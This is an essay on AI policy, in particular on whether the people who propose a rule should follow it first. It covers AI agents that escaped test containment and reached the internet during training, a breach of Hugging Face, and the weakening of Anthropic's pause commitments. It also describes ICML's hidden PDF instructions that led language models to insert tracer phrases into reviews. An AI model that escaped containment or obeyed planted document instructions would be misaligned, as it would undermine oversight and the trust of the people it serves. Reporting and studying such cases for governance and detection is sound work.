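Opponents of compulsory testing can make a reasonable case from these incidents. Testers switched off safeguards that customers' models have, and bystanders suffered as a result. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked its three main incidents. A law would presumably lead to more tests, some of them by organisations with fewer security staff than AISI. New contractors could make the same kind of mistake that AISI made despite being a specialist government institute.

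However, no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to run these tests. Developers test their models for hacking ability because they need to know what safeguards to build, and they would keep doing so without a law, under rules they chose themselves. iTnews notes that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without the filters to invited organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, so without the incidents, those organisations might have discovered it for themselves.

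The burden of containment also looks manageable. AISI was already controlling network access in its other evaluations, and Anthropic restarted outside testing after about a month. The incidents therefore support regulating tests more than abandoning them. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise treats OpenAI's incident as a warning that similar failures will recur with greater consequences.

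A containment clause has to do more than require testers to keep the test off the internet. That requirement alone would have covered AISI's mistake, and Anthropic's too if someone had checked the connection. It would have done little about OpenAI's, because OpenAI thought its test was already offline. A precautionary rule has the same weakness if it relies on a sealed network to leave an agent no credible route to the outside world. The rule also needs live monitoring, someone with the authority to stop the test, and a duty to keep it stopped until the testers understand how an agent got out.

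Such a rule would also have to cover more than formal tests. OpenAI's agents first got online during training, so a rule limited to evaluations would not have covered the earliest warning. It should also apply to whoever runs the agents, whether a developer, a contractor like Irregular or a public body like AISI. Some tests will still need the internet to be realistic. For those, the tester could be required to justify the connection again for each more capable model, which AISI did not do.

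Lawmakers should be more cautious about dictating the tests themselves. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A law that required today's methods could force everyone to keep using bad ones. It is much easier to check whether a test network is really offline, and an inspector could do that before the test begins.

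## Must those who call for limits on AI accept them first?

People who call for limits on the pace of AI have a better excuse for not going first than a tester does. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, while a tester can take a network offline without asking anybody else.

Amodei used to see little sense in slowing AI development, because the models of 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up work on its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

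He divided his plan by who has to agree to each part. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the agreement of the other companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

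The part that Anthropic accepted unilaterally doesn't slow AI development. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, which matters a great deal once a limit exists, but a company can host evaluators and still train models as fast as it likes.

### What the other leaders promised

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk and Hassabis made no commitments of their own, so outsiders had nothing to check.

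Altman did give something up when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have been expensive, but a private company can develop models as quickly as a listed one. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was still preparing its own share sale.

Anthropic has since kept its main promise. It says it has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, in addition to METR. OpenAI and Google signed the White House accord on outside audits. OpenAI also scrapped a model, Astra 6.1, in September. Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that this looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

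In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing in general. Anthropic hopes to formalise its own voluntary steps towards this framework over time. Until it does, outsiders have no fixed wording to hold the company to.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, had already told the companies to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he also told them to stop asking for both an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability.

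*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence against Sacks's suspicion about motives. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say about the danger, but much weaker evidence about what they will do, since a sincere person can still find reasons to keep racing to build AI.

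### Why a company might refuse to go first

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for company A and the second is how good it is for company B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

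Two AI companies, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2. A rule that made both slow down would give each of them 3. A company can therefore sincerely support the rule and still refuse to follow it alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it is the best answer to the charge of hypocrisy.

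A penalty greater than 1 for racing can solve it. Racing against a slow rival then brings less than 3 and racing against a fast one brings less than 1, so both companies slow down. Sacks wants product liability to serve as that penalty. Liability may work for ordinary accidents, but no company can pay out more than it is worth, and victims may struggle to prove which model caused the harm. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. So does Mowshowitz (2026), who calls liability vital but insufficient on its own in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

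Sacks's advice leaves the companies only the option of slowing down alone, because they may not agree on a limit with each other and shouldn't ask the government for one. The table shows that they have a reason to reject that option.

The numbers may be wrong, however. A leader who really thinks that racing could end in catastrophe should not value winning the race so highly. Suppose that racing against a slow rival is worth only 2.5. Slowing down is then A's best reply to a rival that slows down, and A races only out of fear that B will. If q is the probability that B slows down:

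value of slowing down = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

value of racing = 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Slowing down is better when q is above two thirds. In this version, the companies need to see what the others are doing, but nobody needs a penalty. Evaluators with good access could give the companies that information. The more seriously the leaders take their own warnings, the more a voluntary arrangement could achieve and the less they can blame the competition. China complicates this, because Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and an evaluator at Anthropic knows nothing about a laboratory in Beijing.

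### What the excuse doesn't cover

Under the criteria in the table, a company is excused from a step that would be burdensome if it acted alone. For some steps, such as keeping a list of every place where a model runs without filters, the burden is about the same whatever rivals do. A company that recommends those steps for everyone has no reason to wait for others before taking them itself.

The argument also doesn't excuse lobbying against the rule, since a company in this position should want it to pass. In 2024, OpenAI opposed the California safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, arguing among other things that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate instead. A company can reasonably prefer a national law to a state one, and OpenAI could have changed its mind about slowing innovation in the two years since. But Altman's endorsement will be much easier to believe if OpenAI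 names a bill it would accept. Amodei has been more specific. He opposed a 2025 proposal that would have blocked state AI laws without putting a federal one in their place, and he wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

Finally, "we will if they will" is a promise only if someone can tell when the condition has been met. Otherwise, a company could agree with every proposal for years and never act, always saying that the time had not come. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind in July. He was one of 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The statement cites the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Schulman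 added that he would like the companies to start designing those tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Designing them would be a much smaller sacrifice for the companies than slowing down.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic set out its own conditions seven months before Amodei's essay, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table gives three of the policy's four categories of danger.

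| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, including blocking classifiers | A strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
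| carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that they will not do so |
| automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, a central log of AI development, alignment tests and a report with outside review | A strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

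Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage anyway, but does not guarantee it. The two columns differ most on automated research, where Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees".

Part of this argument is convincing, because protecting a model from the hackers of a powerful state is extremely expensive, and a company that stopped work until it had managed this could fall far behind. But the recommendations for automated research also include controls on a developer's own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can get round the rules on using its models. Anthropic plans to search its logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, but it lists the stronger controls only as a recommendation for the industry. A company seems able to restrict its own chief executive without its rivals' cooperation.

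An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match their protections, and delay if it has to.
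- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" has a fairly precise meaning. For now, it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The other conditions are much looser. Anthropic decides what counts as "soon" and as "clear evidence", and a single careless competitor releases it from the promise to delay until it matches the others. The appendix also contains no promise to delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. This may be the most likely case, and it is the one that leads to a race, according to the table.

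The promise for a company in the lead may already matter. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning, and METR thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed the early-warning line for automated research. Even if Anthropic agreed with METR, it could still say that a competitor was close behind. An outside body could settle whether the models crossed the line and whether a competitor is close behind better than Anthropic can.

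### Was the old promise better?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version, in 2024, loosened several details, including the interval between full assessments, which went from three months to as much as six. But it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

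Anthropic's old policy made some exceptions for what others did, so the company slightly oversimplifies when it now explains that the policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The 2023 version could be loosened substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards disaster. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

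The larger change is to the default, which has moved from stopping to continuing. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would stop unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Under version 3.0, it continues unless it can establish that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. The default matters because evidence about competitors is usually poor.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time in February that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. In July he signed the employees' statement, which fits the collective-action argument well. Chris Painter of METR worried in the Time article that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

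Defenders can add that the new policy requires more candor. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, it must say so, publish its comparison with them, and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also made the change before any rival had forced it to decide, and it is better for a company to withdraw a promise it expects to break than to reinterpret it when it comes due.

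Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer that made it. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old default and tightened the exception. Anthropic also revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, after publishing four versions in the two and a half years up to February. Some of those revisions may have been trivial, but a rival can't easily rely on conditions that change every few weeks.

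The table shows that slowing down alone can be bad for the company, whereas Anthropic claims that it can be bad for the world, because responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. That may be true, but it is a factual claim about how much good Anthropic does by staying in front, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

Amodei's evidence for this influence is mostly about recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. GovAI also credits the policy and others like it with providing a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story, but worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think will please Anthropic. He also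 points to a footnote where Amodei concedes that this sort of influence still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could slow down a bit and lose only some of its influence.

### Stay or leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to quit in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejected the usual excuses for racing, that China would otherwise get there first and that each American company trusts only itself, and wrote that none of these companies is prepared to build AI safely.

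Bengio applied the argument to himself. For years he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and could not face the idea that it did harm, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened. He also has a stake in how readers respond, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and tells them in the letter that it lacks "people like you". That is a reason to discount his confidence in LawZero, but not his account of how people talk themselves into staying.

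Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay at an AI company, above all the information and resources that insiders have. Another common argument for staying is that the company will replace a careful employee who leaves with a less careful one. This argument is fairly strong for one person but weaker for a large group, since a company that lost half its safety researchers in a month could not easily replace them.

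Amodei's theory also supports leaving more than he might like. If companies change their practices when candidates turn them down, they should also notice when employees resign and explain why. And insiders' information advantage is shrinking, now that METR's staff can work inside Anthropic without being its employees.

Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had already taken that route. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and said he would soon join the evaluator METR. Having some researchers move to evaluators while others stay seems better than having them all leave, because evaluators need people who know how a developer works, and developers still need people to run the safeguards. This depends on companies continuing to let evaluators in, which the researchers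 who stay can press for.

### Reviewers who bound themselves

AI researchers have faced a smaller version of the same problem in peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. A reviewer who hands a paper to a language model saves hours, but if everyone does it, nobody's paper gets a careful reading. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, set two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use a model to help them understand a paper and polish their writing. The organisers asked reviewers which policy they preferred, and applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

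The organisers then added instructions to the papers' PDF files that human readers couldn't see, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. People checked each suspicious review by hand.

In March 2026 the organisers reported catching 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of the total. Many reviewers at the conference are also authors, who must review other people's papers to have their own considered. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of those submitted, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the ban.

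The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trick catches only people who give the file to a model and paste in the result, not those who retype the passages or edit the review thoroughly. The penalty also hurt co-authors who had done nothing wrong. But unlike the companies' promises, the rule bound many people at once, someone other than the reviewer checked compliance, and losing a paper was much worse than spending a few hours reading. Even so, hundreds of people who had accepted the ban broke it, which is a reason to be wary of relying on voluntary promises when the temptation is much greater.

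### An expert with no such excuse

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, could not blame a collective-action problem for his errors. In 2024, he submitted an expert declaration, under penalty of perjury, to support the Minnesota attorney general's defense of a state law against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) meant to influence elections. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while drafting, and that it had apparently filled in the places he had marked for citations.

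In January 2025 the federal judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, though she allowed another expert's declaration for the state. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but thought the false citations had destroyed the expert's credibility with the court. On the same day she declined to block the law, because one challenger lacked standing and the other had waited too long.

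If anything, the citations illustrated how easily AI can mislead a careful person, which is no evidence against the deepfake law. But the state lost a witness because of them. Hancock could have checked them in perhaps an hour without giving any rival expert an advantage. The judge found it particularly troubling that he normally used reference software to check citations in his academic articles but had not done so for a court.

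## Does passing or failing the test predict how a rule will perform?

No published study seems to have taken a large set of rules, recorded whether their proposers could follow them, and then checked which rules achieved their aims. Any answer therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

A direct study would be hard because governments often don't decide in advance how they will judge a rule. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of OECD member countries set clear benchmarks and performance indicators when they design rules. Research on AI policy has a similar gap. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing how much weight proposals give to different objectives, but deliberately leaves out whether the proposals work. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a way to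 find where universities' written AI policies fail, but leaves to later research the "crucial question" of whether a good result on paper predicts how an institution actually responds.

### Doctors as patients

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, used Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. For doctors and their close relatives, the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than for otherwise similar patients.

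Most doctors don't write guidelines, but they belong to the profession that does, and they tell everybody else to follow them. The gap in adherence was larger for guidelines with a weaker clinical justification, as one would expect if experts skip a rule partly because they can see it isn't very good. This is probably the best reason to think that self-application reveals something about a rule's quality.

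The largest gap, however, was for antibiotics. Under the guidelines, patients should start with a drug that targets a narrow set of bacteria, and doctors' families did this about 6 percentage points less often than other patients, according to Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow*. Two of the researchers, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova, suspect that doctors know these guidelines also exist to slow the spread of resistant bacteria. A broader drug may cure the patient sooner, but it increases the risk of resistance for everyone else. Doctors' breaking this rule is not evidence that it is a bad one, because the rule is needed partly for cases where following it isn't in the patient's interest.

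Doctors' non-compliance can therefore be a sign of either a weak rule or a necessary one. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, also found that physicians followed care guidelines only slightly better than other patients did, and not always. These results measure whether people followed the guidelines, not whether the guidelines made anyone healthier.

### Going first persuades people

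The evidence that self-application persuades people is much better. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues studied a campaign to get households in 58 American towns to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador", often a local official, who promoted the campaign to other residents. Ambassadors who installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than ambassadors who didn't.

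Keen ambassadors might both install panels and work harder, which would make the panels look more persuasive than they were. To account for this, the researchers used whether each ambassador's roof gets enough sun, which affects whether the ambassador installs panels but should have nothing to do with how keen they are. The effect remained when the researchers relied only on these differences between roofs.

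They also ran three randomised survey experiments with a total of 1,805 people. In one, people read an appeal from an ambassador who either had or hadn't installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if not, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are). In another, which covered four less popular habits such as buying only used goods, the gap was 0.33 standard deviations.

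In the remaining experiment, people also learned the ambassador's private views, supposedly from an overheard conversation. An ambassador who believed in solar power but hadn't installed panels got an average of 4.89, while one who had installed them but privately thought they were no good got 2.46. So people were mainly using the ambassador's behaviour to guess what he believed, rather than punishing him for hypocrisy. His behaviour mattered much less once they had a better way to tell.

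A proposer's conduct also affects support for public policy, though by less. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that, in two surveys of about 3,000 Americans, people were less inclined to take a climate researcher's advice on saving energy if the researcher used a lot of energy. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), 3,646 people each read about a researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power, and who used either little or a lot of energy at home. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 with low energy use and 0.07 with high. Support for the policy differed by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

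Everyone asked about the carbon tax read the same description of it. The tax would have cut emissions by the same amount whatever the researcher's heating bill was, so the difference in support was a response to the researcher rather than to the policy.

People aren't very good at weighing a messenger's lapses either. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that people were more sensitive to a researcher's energy use at home than to flying, even though flying adds much more to their carbon footprint. In a further survey of 1,772 people, though, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had reformed was about as credible as one who had always used little energy.

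Failing to set an example may discourage people more than setting one encourages them. Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024), in *Leading by example from high-status individuals*, surveyed 1,267 people in Britain. About four fifths of them read a fictional interview with a politician or celebrity who wanted action on climate change. Some of these leaders had already cut down a lot on flying and meat, and others had not. People approved far more of the leaders who had cut down, and were slightly more willing to change their own habits after reading about them (by 0.19 standard deviations). Support for government investment and international agreements hardly differed. The remaining fifth read similar proposals with no leader attached, and were just as willing to act as people who read about a leader who had cut down. The difference therefore came from the leaders who hadn't, who made people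 less willing to act.

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, surveyed 2,362 Americans and found that climate advocates with very green lifestyles were, if anything, marginally less influential than those with fairly green ones. Advocates who ignored their own advice lost influence, and experts lost much more than neighbours did.

Apart from the solar campaign, these results come from online surveys about imaginary people, and Attari and colleagues say they don't know how far such answers lead to political action. Still, Anthropic seems likely to win more support for its proposals if it admits outside evaluators first, and a rule can't become law without support. But a popular rule can be useless, and the experiments would have produced much the same results with useless policies.

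### What one result is worth

A proposer's failure to follow their own rule can be evidence about how the rule will perform, even though it can't refute the argument for the rule. The strength of that evidence depends on how often proposers break good rules compared with bad ones.

Here, a rule is workable if a willing and competent organisation could follow it. As a made-up example, suppose that 40 of every 100 proposed rules are unworkable, and that proposers who try to follow their own rules fail to do so for 80% of the unworkable ones and 50% of the workable ones.

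| | Proposer fails | Proposer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworkable rules | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Workable rules | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Of the 62 rules that proposers fail, 32 are unworkable, so a failure raises the chance that a rule is unworkable from 40% to about 52%. Of the 38 that they pass, 8 are unworkable, so a pass lowers the chance to about 21%.

Here, failing the test is weak evidence that a rule is unworkable, because proposers also fail to follow half of the workable rules, through carelessness, bad faith or lack of staff. Passing is stronger evidence that a rule is workable, since it is hard to follow an unworkable rule by accident. Yet in public debate, people tend to focus far more on failures.

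Several failures are more informative than one. If three unrelated proposers try the same rule and all fail, the calculation becomes:

chance that the rule is unworkable = (0.4 × 0.8³) / (0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.5³) ≈ 73%

This assumes the testing bodies failed independently. If three of them copied the same careless set-up from one another, the second and third failures add very little evidence.

A pass is almost no evidence that a rule is workable if proposers write rules that they already meet, because they would pass nearly any rule they were prepared to write. Suppose they now pass 90% of the unworkable rules and 95% of the workable ones. They can pass so many unworkable rules because a rule can suit its author and still be unworkable for most of the other organisations that must follow it. Out of 100 rules, proposers pass 36 unworkable ones and 57 workable ones, so a pass lowers the chance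 that a rule is unworkable only from 40% to about 39%.

### Easy standards

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. By the 1990s, several had noticed that states mostly keep their agreements even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and prefer ones they can keep without much effort.

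They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn very little from the number of mistakes.

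Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. They illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Each country gains by cheating while the other keeps its word, and as the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In their example, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. An agreement that survives without any threat probably doesn't require states to change much.

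SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows how little a treaty can require. According to Downs and colleagues, it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned. Both governments could therefore have complied fully while the arms race continued.

Another reason for a company to propose a standard it already meets is that its rivals may not meet it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new testing rule costs every firm $20 million a year. A firm with 10 million customers pays $2 per customer, while a firm with 1 million pays $20. If the smaller firm has to raise its prices or close, the larger one can charge more too, and may easily recover more than its $2 per customer. It would then be better off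 with the rule, even if the tests found nothing.

Such a firm would pass the compliance test honestly, but its record wouldn't show that a small firm could afford the rule or that the tests do any good. A large company's support for a rule is poor evidence of whether the rule is good or a trick, because a safe company would also favour a good safety rule that it already follows.

### When the maker's record misleads

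Some rules have worked although their makers broke them. One example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules from 1948 to 1994. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States limited sugar imports, and Japan restricted beef and citrus, all in violation of the agreement. Downs and colleagues call these a sample of a long list. Trade barriers still fell substantially over those decades, although the agreement may not have been the only cause. Its members set up the World Trade Organization, with faster rulings and automatic permission to retaliate, rather than conclude from the violations that free trade was unworkable.

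The solar campaign is a milder example because it was a voluntary scheme rather than a rule. About two thirds of its ambassadors never installed panels through it, yet the campaign more than tripled the rate at which households adopted them. Anyone who judged it by whether its ambassadors had installed panels would have expected it to fail, though it would probably have done even better with more committed ambassadors.

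Other rules work for the people who develop them but work less well elsewhere. When eight hospitals around the world tried the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in 2007 and 2008, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use such checklists, and they reported doing so almost every time. A study of 101 of them found that the death rate barely changed, from 0.71% to 0.65%. Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The pilot hospitals also had training and a team that wanted the checklist to succeed. Without these, busy staff who are told to use a checklist can tick the boxes without having the conversation they are meant to prompt.

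Safety policies can also work within each company but fail to handle problems that involve several. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that developers' frameworks are fairly good at controlling what one organisation releases but weak at adapting to unexpected events outside it. Few proposals deal with coordination or crisis management. Even if every developer followed its own framework fully, there might still be no plan for an AI agent that escapes from one company and attacks another.

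Sometimes a rule performs as its makers' own compliance would suggest. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 limited the size of their warships, and all of them broke it. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for such ships, and a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Nobody ever brought the violations under control. The failures were quite informative in this case because several governments with different motives were all trying to live under the same limits.

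But Downs and colleagues also call this the most ambitious arms control agreement ever formulated. Ranking treaties by how well their makers complied would put it far below SALT II, which demanded much less. For the same reason, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that governments should judge AI policies by more than compliance figures.

### When the test is informative

A proposer's record of following its own rule is worth consulting when the proposer does much the same thing that the rule governs, has similar reasons to comply, and didn't write the standard to fit itself. Outsiders should also be able to detect a failure.

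The table shows how the earlier example changes when one condition is missing. Every row starts with a 40% chance that the rule is unworkable, and the failure rates are again invented.

| Situation | Known failures: unworkable rules | Known failures: workable rules | Chance the rule is unworkable after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 80% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
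| The proposer doesn't do what the rule governs | 0% | 0% | No failures occur | 40% |
| The proposer has little reason to comply | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Outsiders detect only a quarter of failures | 20% | 12.5% | 52% | 38% |
| The proposer wrote the standard to fit itself | 10% | 5% | 57% | 39% |

A proposer that doesn't do the activity its rule regulates can't fail the test, so its clean record is no evidence of how the rule will perform. A legislature that regulates the training of frontier models but trains none is in this position. If the proposer does something only partly like the regulated activity, its record is evidence only about the part the two activities share.

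Weak incentives mainly make failures less informative. If nobody will fine a public waterworks for a late sample, a late sample is little evidence that the deadline was unreasonable. A pass is still fairly good evidence, because a body that complies when it has little reason to must have found the rule manageable. Nearly all of Australia's agencies appointed a chief AI officer without any threat of a fine, which suggests that they found the requirement manageable.

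Poor detection has the opposite effect. A discovered failure is as informative as before, but a clean record means very little because most failures stay hidden. Good behaviour can make detection worse. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports on a programme in which industrial facilities promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. On average, they had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators also scrutinised them less. Reducing scrutiny may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it makes each further year without a reported violation weaker evidence than the last.

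If the proposer wrote the standard to fit itself, a failure is slightly more informative than usual, because the proposer couldn't meet even a standard it had tailored to itself. But such failures are rare. In the example, they make up only 7 of 100 results, and the other 93 are passes, which provide almost no evidence of how the rule will perform.

Outsiders often can't tell why a proposer chose a standard, but they can ask what the proposer had to change to comply. The European Commission had to renegotiate its contract with Microsoft to comply with the privacy rules, so its eventual pass was informative. A company that meets its own new standard without changing anything has shown only that it can describe what it already does.

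## How can a new proposal be put to the test?

Legislators don't have to wait for a rule to embarrass them. They can try out a draft on paper, using incidents whose dates are already public. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the duty and its purpose.
2. Name the closest comparable thing that the proposer does.
3. Apply the duty to that activity without its exemptions.
4. Record what breaks.
5. Decide whether the cause is will, capacity or the rule.
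6. Amend the rule and repeat.

Deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents make a good example, because New York and California chose very different ones.

### The duty and its purpose

New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

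California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm, such as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

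Both legislatures wanted public authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". LawAI, a legal research group, adds that companies know much more about AI than governments do, and that reports of real incidents help close the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, also treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The drafter's purpose matters because officials can still learn from a report that arrives seven months late, but it is useless as a warning.

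### The closest comparable activity

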